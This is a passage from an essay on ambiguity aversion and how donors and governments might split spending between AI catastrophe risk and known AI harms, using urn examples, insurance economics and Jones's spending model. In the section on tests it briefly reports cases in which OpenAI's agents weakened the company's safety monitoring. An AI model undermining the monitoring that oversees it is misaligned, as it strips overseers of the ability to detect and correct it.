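To use this advice, she has to know how much others spend on each. AlgorithmWatch's figure of $336 million for AI safety research covers only one grant-maker. Spending on known harms is probably even harder to add up, because courts, regulators and companies' compliance departments do much of the work and don't usually record it as spending on AI.

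## Whether the aversion is to an uncertain world or to an uncertain contribution

For a donor who follows maxmin, the choice between the two programmes can depend on whether she cares about how well the world goes or about how much she adds to it. The catastrophe programme is worth 38 units in the first case and only 2 in the second.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that ambiguity aversion favours malaria nets over work against extinction only if the donor dislikes ambiguity about her own contribution. They think an altruist who dislikes ambiguity at all has better reason to dislike it in the state of the world. They consider that state very ambiguous already, citing estimates of extinction risk from about 1% to 50%, and see no reason to think that preparing for pandemics, for example, would add to the ambiguity. This is a fallback argument, since they also consider ambiguity aversion irrational.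 A later version of their paper is a chapter in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

They illustrate the point with Ellsberg's urns. Suppose Anna holds a ticket that pays $100 if the ball from the unknown urn is red, and she thinks that urn has between 40 and 60 red balls. Someone gives her a second ticket, which pays $100 on black, and lets her choose the urn.

- If she chooses the known urn, the new ticket is worth exactly $50, and her two tickets together are worth between $90 and $110.
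- If she chooses the unknown urn, the new ticket is worth between $40 and $60, but her two tickets together pay exactly $100, because one of them must win.

Anna prefers the known urn if she looks only at the new ticket, but the unknown one if she looks at everything she stands to win. Buchak makes the related point that a donor who cares only about the difference she makes treats the rest of the world as if nothing in it were uncertain.

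The catastrophe programme is like Anna's second ticket, since it does the most good when things are otherwise worst. It narrows the range of expected totals slightly, from 1,800 units to 1,764. But not all safety work is like this. Suppose a method of supervising AI works well on controllable systems and fails on systems that resist control. It might remove a fifth of the danger if the probability of catastrophe, p, is 1%, and none of it if p is 19%. It would be worth 20 units in the first case and nothing in the second, or 10 on average if the two probabilities are equally likely. A doner who puts a weight of 0.75 on the worst case would value it at only 5 units, even if she cared only about the world and not about her own part in it. So Greaves and MacAskill's reply has to be checked for each programme.

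### Benevolence and the wish to make a difference

In a 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Greaves and MacAskill, with Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, asked why an altruist should care about the world and not about her contribution. They define a purely benevolent person as one who prefers one option to another exactly when it is better. Someone who wants to make a difference prefers the option under which she herself improves things most. These two people usually prefer the same option, which is why philanthropists' common talk of "making a difference" seems harmless.

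They can differ, though. Jacinta and Abdullah both see a child drowning, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who saves the child. One can avoid this mistake by measuring the difference a person makes as the difference between the outcome of her action and the outcome if she had done nothing. By that measure, Jacinta does best by leaving the rescue to Abdullah.

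Even this measure can produce strange wishes. Jon is about to help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 others will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Jon hopes it is severe, because then he saves more people. Nobody would think this way about his own health. A man with a disease that threatens to take 20 years of his life, of which treatment could win back six, would not be glad to have it instead of a milder one that threatens to take three years, of which treatment could win back two. Similarly, the catastrophe programme does 19 times as much good if p is 19% as if p is 1%, but a donor who funds it should still hope that p is 1%.

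Jon's wish is harmless because he can't choose how bad the landslide is. Problems arise when people dislike being unsure what their own actions will achieve.

### Two bets that cancel out

Greaves and colleagues show this with two people, Bussaba and Rochana, who each choose an urn to bet on. Someone will draw one ball from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A winning bet on the known urn saves 10 lives. A winning bet on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10 + x lives. Let x be 0.5, and suppose both women think the probability of black in the unknown urn is between 0.4 and 0.6.

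1. Betting on the known urn, Bussaba saves 0.5 × 10 = 5 lives in expectation.
2. Betting on the unknown urn, she saves 0.4 × 10.5 = 4.2 lives at worst and 0.6 × 10.5 = 6.3 at best. With a weight of α on the worst case, this is worth 6.3 − 2.1α.
3. She prefers the known urn if 5 is greater than 6.3 − 2.1α, which requires α to be above about 0.62. Rochana's calculation is the same.
4. If both choose the known urn, exactly one of them wins, so they save 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would again have won, and they would have saved the equivalent of 10.5.

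Each woman avoids ambiguity about her own contribution, and together they are certain to do less good than they could have. Their total was not ambiguous as long as they both used the same urn.

If they cared about the total instead, they could still go wrong, but the mistake would be easier to correct. With α at 0.75, Bussaba values her options as follows:

| What Bussaba cares about | Rochana's urn | Bussaba bets on the known urn | Bussaba bets on the unknown urn |
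|---|---|---|---|
| The lives she saves herself | Either | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| All the lives saved | Known | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| All the lives saved | Unknown | 9.7 | 10.5 |

In the lower two rows, Bussaba does best by matching Rochana. They might both settle on the known urn if each expected the other to, but a phone call would be enough for them to switch to the unknown one. In the top row a phone call would not help, because Bussaba prefers the known urn whatever Rochana does. They would need an agreement that neither could break. Bussaba would sign one, since it would turn the 5 lives that Rochana expects to save alone into a certain 10.5, and that difference of 5.5 is not ambiguous.

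### What the urn case proves

Greaves and colleagues say that a group faces *strong collective defeat* when its members agree on the probabilities but every stable combination of their choices is certainly worse than some other combination. A combination is stable if nobody would want to change their own choice while the others kept theirs. Strong collective defeat can't happen if the members also share the same values and maximise expected value, because the combination with the highest expected value is then always stable.

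They conclude that a dislike of ambiguity about one's own contribution can't be pure benevolence. That dislike is the only explanation left for the result, since Bussaba and Rochana have no false beliefs about each other and agree about the urns.

The case against the corresponding form of *risk* aversion is stronger, because it goes wrong even for one person acting alone. Suppose a fair coin decides how good the world will be:

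| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 22 |

A leads to 10 or 20 with equal chances, and B leads to 10 or 22 with equal chances. B *stochastically dominates* A, meaning that it is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to exceed 20. It is hard to see how anyone who cared only about the world could choose A. But A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands, while B adds either nothing or 22, so a person who is risk-averse about her own contribution may well choose A. For example, she would choose A if she valued a contribution at its square root, which gives an expected value of 3.2 for A and 2.3 for B.

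Greaves and colleagues have no such example for ambiguity aversion, and under the α-maxmin rule none is possible. If B dominates A under every prior, it has the higher expected value under every prior. Subtracting what would have happened anyway takes the same amount from both expected values under each prior, so B still has the better worst case and the better best case. A lone donor who dislikes ambiguity about her contribution can therefore always respect stochastic dominance. The argument against her depends only on what happens when several people share her attitude.

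How much this matters depends on whether benevolent people can ever defeat each other in this way. Greaves and colleagues admit that their argument isn't watertight, and one of their own examples is awkward for it. Hong and Liu both care only about how many people live, but Hong is risk-averse and Liu isn't. Each can choose A or B:

| | Liu chooses A | Liu chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Hong chooses A | 50 or 150 lives | 1 or 201 lives |
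| Hong chooses B | 98 lives | 49 or 149 lives |

The lower number in each pair applies if a coin lands heads. Liu prefers B whatever Hong does, because it saves one more life on average. Hong also prefers B whatever Liu does, because it avoids the wider gamble. Together they save 49 or 149 lives when they could have saved 50 or 150. Greaves and colleagues suggest that one of the two may not be truly benevolent, or that the definition of defeat should exclude cases where people merely fail to match their degrees of aversion. If the first suggestion is right, benevolence might require neutrality about risk, and presumably about ambiguity too. That would also rule out the aversion over total value that supports work against catastrophe. The second suggestion seems more plausible, but it makes the argument depend partly on a judgment about which failures count as defeat.

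### Whether donors to AI programmes defeat each other

Bussaba and Rochana lose out because their ambiguous bets cancel, which doesn't happen in the original budget example. Suppose two donors each dislike ambiguity about their own contribution, so both fund known-harms programmes with k = 15 and together do 30 units of good. Funding two catastrophe programmes instead would have done 4 units if p is 1% and 76 if it is 19%. That could have been better or worse, so their aversion has not led to a definite loss.

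If the donors could back rival lines of research, their choices could lead to a definite loss. Suppose p is known to be 10%, and two research programmes rest on opposing theories of how AI systems go wrong. One would remove 4% of the danger and the other nothing, but nobody knows which. Funding either one alone is worth between 0 and 40 units. With α at 0.75, each donor values that at 10 units and so chooses 15 units of known-harms work instead. Together they do 30 units of good, while funding both programmes would have done 40 whichever theory was right. The loss is in expected value, and nobody would observe it, because a catastrophe might or might not happen in either case.

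The collective-defeat argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that the aversion is benevolent, but it doesn't show that donors make the world worse when the aversion leads them to fund work on known harms.

### Meaning in life

A donor might accept all this and still want her own gift to achieve something. Greaves and colleagues think this is what many people really have in mind. If she gives to a malaria charity over her lifetime, she may save hundreds of children and can reasonably feel that her life mattered. If she gives the same money to reduce extinction risk, it will almost certainly change nothing, and she may feel that her sacrifice was wasted.

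They reply that this motive tends to undermine itself. If the donor hoped to give her life meaning by being benevolent, and then learns that her way of choosing conflicts with benevolence, it is odd for her to keep finding meaning in it. They call the attitude a "semi-egoistic halfway house". They also distinguish it from familiar conflicts between benevolence and other moral reasons. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a traveller can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them himself. His reluctance to kill is a moral reason distinct from benevolence, even if he ought to overcome it. The donor's wish to make a difference is harder to defend this way, because she usually intended it as benevolence from the start.

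This argument is persuasive for a donor who wants to do as much good as she can, but less so for one who never claimed to be purely benevolent, and few people are. The attitude also isn't always about oneself. Many people would object if a foundation they had nothing to do with took money from malnourished children and spent it on research that will probably change nothing, even though neither choice would make their own lives more meaningful. Greaves and colleagues allow for other explanations, such as a sense that compassion or justice requires helping people who are suffering now, but those reasons don't depend on ambiguity.

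A more practical defence is that people know far more about the effects of their own actions than about the state of the world. Parents look after their own children partly because they know what those children need, and the world is probably better for it. A donor might likewise concentrate on getting good results from her own gift and not worry about the state of the world. This may be sensible when the state of the world has little bearing on her choice, but with AI catastrophe it matters a great deal, because the value of reducing a danger depends on how great the danger is.

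### Accountability and limited mandates

Officials have a better excuse than donors for caring about their own contribution, because they have to justify what they spend. But they can do that without avoiding every ambiguous programme. Suppose the two donors who could back rival lines of research were instead two agencies of one government. If parliament punishes any agency whose project fails, both will choose the safe 15 units, and parliament will get 30 units for its money when it could have had 40. Parliament would do better to judge the agencies on whether their bets were reasonable and to look at their combined results.

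A limited mandate is a stronger defence. Buchak notes that the background is less uncertain for someone who focuses on a particular issue, cause or place. An agency that exists to prevent housing discrimination should judge its options by how fairly people get housing. The probability of an AI catastrophe is mostly outside that measure, so there is little background ambiguity for the agency's work to offset. It can then prefer a programme with known effects without being self-regarding, because it still cares about an outcome, though only in one field.

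This justifies the agency's choices within its field, but a legislature can't use it to decide how to divide money between that agency and one that works on catastrophic risks. It also assumes that another agency is responsible for those risks. If every agency sticks to its own field and none of the fields includes AI catastrophe, nobody will weigh that danger.

### Governments

A government's actions can be a large part of the outcome, so in one respect the difference it makes and the total amount to much the same thing. A government that controls both research agencies can fund both theories, and the 40 units it gains are free of ambiguity even if it cares only about its own contribution. Greaves and colleagues point out that a group can't suffer strong collective defeat if its members care about the difference they make *together*. But they ask why the group should be limited to any particular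 set of people. Two governments that each cared about their own contribution could make the same mistake as Bussaba and Rochana, and the natural remedy is to widen the group until it includes everyone, which leads back towards ordinary benevolence.

In another respect, size makes the disagreement more serious. Suppose a government could remove the whole danger in the budget example. Doing so is worth 1,900 units under maxmin over total value, but only 100 under maxmin over the difference made. A government that used the second figure would rather spend the money on known-harms work worth 101 units, although its citizens may be facing an expected loss of 1,900.

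Governments also seldom start from nothing, and the difference they make depends on what counts as doing nothing. Greaves and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. Suppose a government already runs the catastrophe programme and considers moving the money to known harms, with k = 15. Compared with carrying on, the move gains 13 units if p is 1% and loses 23 if p is 19%, so under maxmin over the difference made, the government leaves the money where it is. If it had started with the known-harms programme, moving to the catastrophe programme would lose 13 units if p is 1% and gain 23 if p is 19%, so it would again keep the programme it already had. Under maxmin over total value, the government chooses the catastrophe programme in both cases.

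A large actor can, however, add so much ambiguity of its own that Greaves and MacAskill's reply fails. Anna's second ticket insured the first because both paid the same amount. Suppose the second pays $300 on black instead of $100. Her two tickets together are worth between $180 and $220 if she takes the second on the unknown urn, and between $190 and $210 if she takes it on the known urn. If she follows maxmin, she now prefers the known urn even though she cares about her total winnings. She switches once the second ticket pays more than twice as much as the first.

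A programme that only removes danger can't overshoot like this, because at most it removes all of the danger, but a ban on advanced AI might. Suppose a ban would certainly prevent the catastrophe but give up benefits worth anything from 0 to 1,950 units, while the expected loss without it is between 100 and 1,900. The ban is slightly better at the midpoint, with a loss of 975 units compared with 1,000, but its worst case is worse, so a government that applied maxmin to total value would reject it. For a measure this large, ambiguity aversion may not favour action against catastrophe, even for someone who cares about the world and not about their own contribution.

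### Long-run effects of work on known harms

The k units are only the direct benefit of the known-harms programme, as in Mogensen's argument for cluelessness. Greaves and colleagues think the long-run effects of near-term programmes are at least as ambiguous as those of work on existential risk, and quite possibly more so. They set this point aside, but it matters to the choice because a donor who dislikes ambiguity about her contribution has no obvious reason to count only the part she can measure.

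Suppose the later effects of the known-harms programme could be anything from 20 units of harm to 20 units of good. With k = 15, its full value lies between −5 and 35 units, and a donor whose α is 0.75 values it at 5 rather than 15. If she cares about the difference she makes, she values the catastrophe programme at 11 units, so she funds that. But if the catastrophe programme also has side effects, equally ambiguous and unrelated to the danger, they lower its value by the same 10 units, to 1, and she goes back to funding known harms. Long-run effects therefore reverse her choice only if they are more ambiguous for work on known harms than for work on catastrophe, and nobody has shown that they are.

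## Whether the unknown lies in the hazard or in the remedy

If a donor cares about how well the world goes, and not about her own part in it, how ambiguity aversion affects her choice depends on where the ambiguity lies. She may not know how probable an AI catastrophe is (*hazard ambiguity*), or how much a programme would reduce its probability or damage (*effect ambiguity*). Real programmes nearly always involve both. Hazard ambiguity usually makes work against catastrophe more attractive to her, and effect ambiguity makes it less attractive.

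### A measure that may be unnecessary and a measure that may fail

Work against a catastrophe can be useless either because the catastrophe would never have happened or because it happens despite the work. Suppose a future without a catastrophe is worth 100 units, and the donor could instead do 1 unit of good for certain by reducing a known harm.

In the first case, the measure against catastrophe is sure to work but may be unnecessary:

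| Option | Catastrophe would otherwise happen | World is safe anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Known good | 1 | 101 |
| Measure against catastrophe | 100 | 100 |

If the donor follows maxmin and considers every probability possible, she values the measure at 100 units and the known good at 1, so she chooses the measure.

In the second case, a catastrophe is sure to happen without the measure, but the measure may fail:

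| Option | Measure works | Measure fails |
|---|---|---|
| Known good | 1 | 1 |
| Measure against catastrophe | 100 | 0 |

The measure is now worth nothing at worst, so she chooses the known good.

A donor who dislikes ambiguity about the difference she makes would choose the known good in both cases. When she subtracts the result of doing nothing, which is 0 or 100 in the first case and 0 in the second, the two tables become identical. In both, the known good adds 1 and the measure adds 100 or nothing. So the location of the unknown matters to an ambiguity-averse donor only if she judges the state of the world rather than the difference she makes.

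The second result is also quite fragile. Under the α-maxmin rule, the measure that may fail is worth 100(1 − α), so the donor prefers the known good only if α is above 0.99. More generally, if the known good is worth k units, she chooses the measure in the first case if α is above k/100, and the known good in the second case if α is above 1 − k/100. With k = 30 and an α of 0.75, she funds the measure if she is unsure only whether it is needed, and the known good if she is unsure only whether the measure will work.

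If she doubts both the hazard and the remedy, there are three possibilities: the world is doomed anyway, the measure is decisive, or the world is safe anyway. If she considers every assignment of probabilities to these possible, the known good wins by exactly k units, whatever her α. Both options do worst if the world is doomed and best if it is safe, so the rule gives no weight to the possibility that the measure would save everyone. This looks more like a fault in the rule than a reason to give up on prevention. She doesn't need to know much to avoid this result. If every prior in her set gives the measure at least a 2% chance of being decisive, it beats a known good of 1 unit under all of them.

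### Self-insurance and self-protection

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished *self-insurance*, which reduces the size of a loss, from *self-protection*, which reduces its probability. If you are worried about burglars, putting your jewellery in a safe is self-insurance and installing an alarm is self-protection.

Alary and colleagues found that ambiguity aversion raises spending on self-insurance when only the probability of the loss is ambiguous. It also leads people to insure a larger share of a loss, but it lowers spending on self-protection when the effort cuts the probability of loss by the same amount under every prior. Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, had found that ambiguity aversion raises spending on self-protection when the effort cuts that probability by the same proportion under every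 prior.

An example shows why both results are correct. Suppose Anna has $100 and may lose $75 of it. She thinks the probability of the loss is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. She is risk-averse and values w dollars at √w, so $100 is worth 10 to her and $25 is worth 5. One more dollar is worth 0.05 to her if she has $100 and 0.10 if she has $25. She acts on a probability q, which is the average, 30%, if she is neutral towards ambiguity and 50% if she follows maxmin.

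1. Anna pays for prevention whether or not the loss then happens. Each dollar she spends therefore costs her 0.10q + 0.05(1 − q), which is 0.065 if she is neutral and 0.075 if she follows maxmin.
2. Having one more dollar after a loss is worth 0.10q to her. Dividing this by the cost of a dollar, she will pay 46 cents for it if she is neutral and 67 cents if she follows maxmin.
3. Cutting the probability by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (10 − 5) = 0.05, whatever q is. She will pay 77 cents for this if she is neutral but only 67 cents if she follows maxmin.
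4. Removing a hundredth of the probability, whatever the probability is, is worth 0.05q. She will pay 23 cents if she is neutral and 33 cents if she follows maxmin.

Ambiguity aversion makes every kind of prevention feel like a greater sacrifice. It also raises the benefit of self-insurance or a proportional cut by more than enough to make up for this. It doesn't raise the benefit of a fixed cut, which therefore becomes less attractive.

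Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, argued that people often pay for prevention long before they face the danger. Someone may take up sport at 30 to avoid a heart attack at 70. The money or effort then comes out of a present that involves no ambiguity. Suppose Anna has $100 now and will have another $100 later, of which she may lose $75. A dollar spent now costs her 0.05 whatever she believes about the loss, and her answers change as follows:

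| What Anna buys | Pays at the time: neutral | Pays at the time: maxmin | Pays in advance: neutral | Pays in advance: maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 more if the loss happens | $0.46 | $0.67 | $0.60 | $1.00 |
| One percentage point off the probability | $0.77 | $0.67 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| A hundredth of the probability removed | $0.23 | $0.33 | $0.30 | $0.50 |

When Anna pays in advance, ambiguity aversion is no longer a reason against a fixed cut. In the smooth model, it can increase her spending on one if her aversion weakens as her prospects improve. Berger calls this trait ambiguity prudence and compares it to the trait that makes people save more when their future income is risky.

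AI safety spending also comes before the danger it addresses, so Berger's version fits it better than the one in which people pay at the same time as they face the danger.

### Whether prevention brings the estimates together

Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, found that constant ambiguity aversion (the same however good or bad the prospects are) raises the best level of preventive effort when more effort reduces experts' disagreement about the probability of a catastrophe, and lowers it when more effort increases that disagreement. Disagreement here is the variance of the experts' probability estimates at a given level of effort.

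Efforts to prevent a catastrophe reduce disagreement about its probability if, on average, they reduce the probability most under the pessimists' estimates. A proportional cut does this. For example, halving the probability turns estimates of 10% and 50% into 5% and 25%, which are closer together. A fixed cut of five percentage points turns them into 5% and 45%, which are as far apart as before.

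Berger and colleagues tested the condition on a possible collapse of the Atlantic circulation, the ocean current that carries heat towards the North Atlantic. In interviews published in 2007, climate scientists estimated the probability of a collapse at different levels of warming by 2100. At 2°C, four gave at least 5%. At 4°C, three gave at least 40%, and at 6°C, two gave 90% while three gave zero. The scientists disagreed less at lower levels of warming, so ambiguity aversion supported larger cuts in emissions. The pattern of disagreement affected the result much more than ambiguity prudence did.

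The curves that Berger and colleagues fitted to these answers assume that all the experts would give a probability of zero if there were no warming. That assumption is fairly safe for climate. It is much harder to name an amount of AI safety research that everyone would agree removes the danger, since some people think nobody can control a sufficiently advanced AI. The nearest equivalent to zero warming is a world in which nobody builds such systems.

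### The budget example with an uncertain remedy

The same test works for the catastrophe programme. The average worth in each row below gives equal probability to the two ends of the donor's range, and the last column applies maxmin to total value.

| What the donor believes | Probability without the programme | Probability with it | Average worth | Worth under maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It removes 2% of the danger | 1% to 19% | 0.98% to 18.62% | 20 | 38 |
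| It cuts the probability by 0.2 points | 1% to 19% | 0.8% to 18.8% | 20 | 20 |
| It removes between 0 and 4% of a known danger | 10% | 9.6% to 10% | 20 | 0 |
| It removes 4% of a small danger but 0.2% of a large one | 1% to 19% | 0.96% to 18.96% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The first two results are familiar and fit the condition on disagreement, because a proportional cut narrows the range and a fixed cut leaves its width unchanged.

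In the third row, as in Buchak's example of insurance with an uncertain effect, ambiguity arises only if the donor gives, because the effect of her money is uncertain. The programme has no value under maxmin, so she would rather fund a known-harms programme that did a single unit of good.

The remedy in the last row works better when catastrophe is less likely. If p is 1%, it removes 4% of the danger and is worth 4 units. If p is 19%, it removes 0.2% and is worth 3.8. The high probability of catastrophe, which made the programme so valuable in the first row, no longer makes it more valuable. People who argue for guarding against an ambiguous catastrophe usually assume that the remedy works about equally well in the worst case, and critics should challenge that assumption.

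A donor will usually be unsure of both numbers. Suppose p is either 1% or 19% and the programme removes either nothing or 4% of the danger, with all four combinations equally likely. The average worth is again 20 units, but the rules disagree badly about what to do with it:

- Maxmin credits the programme with nothing, because in the worst case p is 19% and the programme fails.
- The α-maxmin rule values it at 4(1 − α), or 1 unit if α is 0.75. The best case is a small danger of which the programme removes 4%, so the rule never considers the combination in which the programme does 76 units of good.
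- The smooth model with λ = 0.001 values it at about 32.2 units, hardly less than the 32.8 it would be worth if the share were a known 2%.

Doubt about the remedy has little effect in the smooth model because doubt about the hazard is so much larger. The expected total differs by 1,800 units between the two values of p, while the programme's success or failure changes it by 76 units at most. So a donor unsure of both the hazard and the remedy could use ambiguity aversion to defend either choice, depending on her rule. The smooth model seems more reasonable here, since the other two rules give no weight to the possibility that accounts for most of the programme's value. But to use it, she has to estimate how likely the programme is to work.

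### Jones's spending model under maxmin

The same contrast appears, with much larger consequences, in Jones's model of spending on AI safety. Jones assumes that spending x changes the probability of extinction to

δ(x) = δ₀·(1 − φ·r(x)),

where δ₀ is the probability without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and r(x) rises from 0 towards 1 as spending grows. This is a proportional cut. In the simulations, δ₀ ranges from 0 to 2% and φ from 0 to 1, a range that rules out nothing.

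Jones maximises expected utility, but one can also apply maxmin to the model. If only δ₀ is ambiguous and the other parameters keep their main values, the planner acts as though the risk were 2%, and the best share of GDP to spend is 23.2%, compared with 15.8% for a risk of 1%. If φ is ambiguous too, the worst case is a risk of 2% that no spending can reduce, so the planner spends nothing.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, suggested this kind of rule when discussing the paper. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari proposed choosing the action a that maximises

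the minimum, over all π in Π, of π(a)·u(catastrophe, a) + (1 − π(a))·u(no catastrophe, a).

Each π here is a curve that gives the probability of catastrophe for every possible action. One curve might start high and fall steeply as spending rises, and another might start equally high and stay flat. An expert survey that covers only today's probability of catastrophe can't distinguish between these two curves. A set of such curves represents uncertainty about both the hazard and the remedy.

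Lashkari also questioned Jones's comparison with Covid-19. People knew what they gave up by shutting shops and staying at home, and the disease clearly caused individual deaths. Lashkari asked whether the danger from AI is more speculative and the nature of the investment less clear. Doubt about the danger, taken alone, would lead an ambiguity-averse planner to spend more, while doubt about the investment would lead her to spend less.

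### Doubts about a vaccine

Vaccination is a close parallel, because a vaccine's side effects can also cause harm. In *On the effect of uncertainty on personal vaccination decisions*, Courbage and Peter (2021) used the α-maxmin rule to compare uncertainty about a vaccine with uncertainty about the disease. They found that uncertainty about how well the vaccine works, or how often it has side effects, always reduces vaccination among ambiguity-averse people, while uncertainty about the disease can increase or reduce it.

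Not knowing the chance of falling ill can put an ambiguity-averse person off a vaccine. In the model, the vaccine lowers the chance of illness by a fixed amount, so it prevents no more illness when the disease is common than when it is rare. But some vaccinated people still fall ill, and side effects may be harder to bear for someone who is already sick. Someone for whom this is true finds the vaccine less attractive when illness is more likely, and ambiguity aversion makes her act as though illness were more likely. For people who mind side effects more when they are healthy, ambiguity aversion makes the vaccine more attractive.

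Courbage and Peter conclude that health authorities can always encourage vaccination by reducing uncertainty about the vaccine, whereas reducing uncertainty about the disease may discourage some people. If the same holds for AI, better evidence about which safety measures work would help the catastrophe programme more than a more precise estimate of p. It would also mean that anyone trying to prevent spending on AI safety would do better to spread doubt about the remedies than about the danger.

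### Tests, research, a pause and resilience

Applying these results to particular AI programmes requires inference, because nobody has measured how much any programme lowers the probability of a catastrophe. Jones had to model effects ranging from none to complete success.

Safety testing has the best evidence of having an effect, since companies reportedly use the findings of Britain's AI Security Institute. But a test reduces danger only if somebody acts on the results, and tests may work least well on the most dangerous systems. The cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring support the pattern in the last row of the budget table, where a remedy fails when the danger is greatest, but only weakly, because OpenAI did find out.

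An ambiguity-averse donor may undervalue the information a test provides. Suppose a test could reveal whether p is 1% or 19% before the donor chose between the catastrophe programme, which removes 2% of the danger, and 15 units of known-harms work. If she maximises expected value, she gains 6.5 units on average, because she can switch to known harms when the danger is small. In the smooth model with λ = 0.001, the test is worth only about 1.9 units to her. It is worth nothing under maxmin over total value, because learning that p is 1% helps only in a world she wasn't worried about. A maxmin donor therefore has a reason to fund tests only if they lead somebody to make AI safer.

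The value of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, depends on why the probability of catastrophe, p, might be high. If a pessimist thinks p is 19% because companies neglect precautions that researchers could develop fairly easily, research would remove a larger share of a large danger, and hazard ambiguity would strengthen the case for it. If she thinks p is 19% because the problem may be close to impossible to solve, research would remove a smaller share, and the case would weaken. Two people can therefore agree on the whole range of p and still disagree about whether ambiguity supports the research. Surveys of experts would be more useful to a donor if they covered the reasons p might be high as well as p itself.

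Research might also backfire by speeding up AI development. Lashkari points out that most of the proposals for reducing AI risk in a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and others would also affect how AI develops, so it is hard to treat safety spending as separate from AI development.

A permanent, perfectly enforced ban on advanced AI is the closest match to the measure in the first table, which is sure to work but may be unnecessary. The important difference is that the donor gave up 1 unit in that table, whereas a ban might give up most of what makes the future good. If a ban gave up 60 of the 100 units, the donor would need an α above 0.6 to support it.

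Suppose instead that some countries pause temporarily. This would either remove 6% of the danger, because researchers used the time well, or add 2% to it, because less careful developers took the lead. If the two outcomes are equally likely and p is again either 1% or 19%, the pause is worth 20 units on average. Its value is −38 under maxmin over total value, which is worse than doing nothing, but about 30 under the smooth model with λ = 0.001. Someone who supports a pause out of caution has to explain why her caution doesn't extend to the possibility that the pause adds to the danger.

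Societal resilience includes emergency stocks of medicine, defences against cyberattacks and backup systems to keep hospitals running. Resilience is self-insurance, because it reduces the damage if a catastrophe happens. In *Does Ambiguity Aversion Raise the Optimal Level of Effort?*, an earlier version of the paper on prevention, Berger likewise compared self-insurance to adapting to climate change, and self-protection to preventing it. If resilience reduced the loss in the budget example by 2%, from 10,000 units to 9,800, it would be worth 2 units at p = 1% and 38 at p = 19%, the same as a programme that removed 2% of the probability, so hazard ambiguity favours it. Resilience also doesn't depend on any theory of how AI systems go wrong, and it seems unlikely to speed up AI development.

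But resilience can fail in the worst case too. Berger and colleagues left adaptation out of their climate model because they thought it could do little against catastrophic impacts, and emergency stocks can't help if no one survives. Resilience would be more useful against disasters that leave survivors. Lashkari asks whether existential catastrophes might include some disasters of this kind, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of economic and political power, although hospital backups wouldn't do much about either. An ambiguity-averse donor therefore has a much stronger reason to fund resilience if she mainly fears a terrible but survivable event than if she mainly fears extinction.

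### Experiments on insurance and precaution

In laboratory experiments, people respond to ambiguity much less strongly than maxmin would imply. Di Mauro and Maffioletti (1996), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Ambiguity*, gave each of 82 students at the University of York £10 that they might lose. The students bid in an auction to remove the danger. Some could reduce the probability of the loss to zero and others its size, which are equivalent. The probability was 3%, 20%, 50% or 80%. In half of the scenarios the students knew it exactly, and in the rest they received only a rough estimate, a range or four conflicting figures.

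When the probability was around 3%, the average student bid 1.1 to 3.7 times as much if it was ambiguous, depending on the version. The pattern was irregular at higher probabilities, and the overall effect of ambiguity was weak. Seventeen students, most of them studying economics, behaved as expected-utility theory predicts. Another 27 tended to avoid ambiguity when a loss was unlikely but to prefer it when a loss was likely. Only two bid as maxmin requires. Describing the purchase as self-insurance or as self-protection made little difference.

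The students could remove the danger completely, so this experiment can't show how people respond to partial cuts in risk, where Snow's result differs from that of Alary and colleagues. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* (Bajtelsmit, Coats and Thistle, 2015) came closer by letting people choose between precaution and insurance. Participants were more likely to buy insurance when the probability of a loss rose by an ambiguous amount. When they couldn't buy insurance, they invested less in precaution if the probability was ambiguous than if they knew it. Bajtelsmit and colleagues think this may help explain why people buy so much liability insurance instead of taking more care.

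This fits the theory for fixed cuts, in which ambiguity aversion raises spending on insurance and lowers spending on precaution. If people reacted to AI the same way, an ambiguous danger would make them more willing to pay for compensation schemes and emergency stocks but less willing to pay for prevention. However, a laboratory result about financial losses is weak evidence for how people would respond to AI catastrophe, especially since nobody can buy insurance against extinction.

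Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Demand for Insurance*, surveyed a representative sample of American households. In their preliminary results, people were willing to pay much more for insurance when the probability of the loss was ambiguous or depended on several stages of chance. They also found that more risk-averse people tended to be less averse to these kinds of uncertainty. In the York experiment, the two attitudes were unrelated.

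If the American results hold up, few people may have strong forms of both aversions. This matters for Buchak's view that many donors have both and so feel pulled towards different programmes.

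## How people, officials and insurers respond to unknown probabilities of loss

Ellsberg's urns offered people an even chance of winning a prize, whereas most forecasters consider an AI catastrophe an unlikely and enormous loss. People who avoid unknown odds of winning a prize don't necessarily avoid unknown odds when they face a loss or an improbable outcome. If few people are averse to ambiguity about unlikely losses, neither those who prioritize known AI harms nor those who prioritize catastrophe can appeal to that aversion as an attitude most people already have.

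### Gains and losses, likely and unlikely

In *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), Trautmann and van de Kuilen reviewed the experiments and found that people tend to avoid ambiguity when they have a high chance of winning or a low chance of losing, and to prefer it when they have a low chance of winning or a high chance of losing. Baillon and Bleichrodt found the same pattern for bets on stock indices in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (2015), so it isn't limited to experiments with urns.

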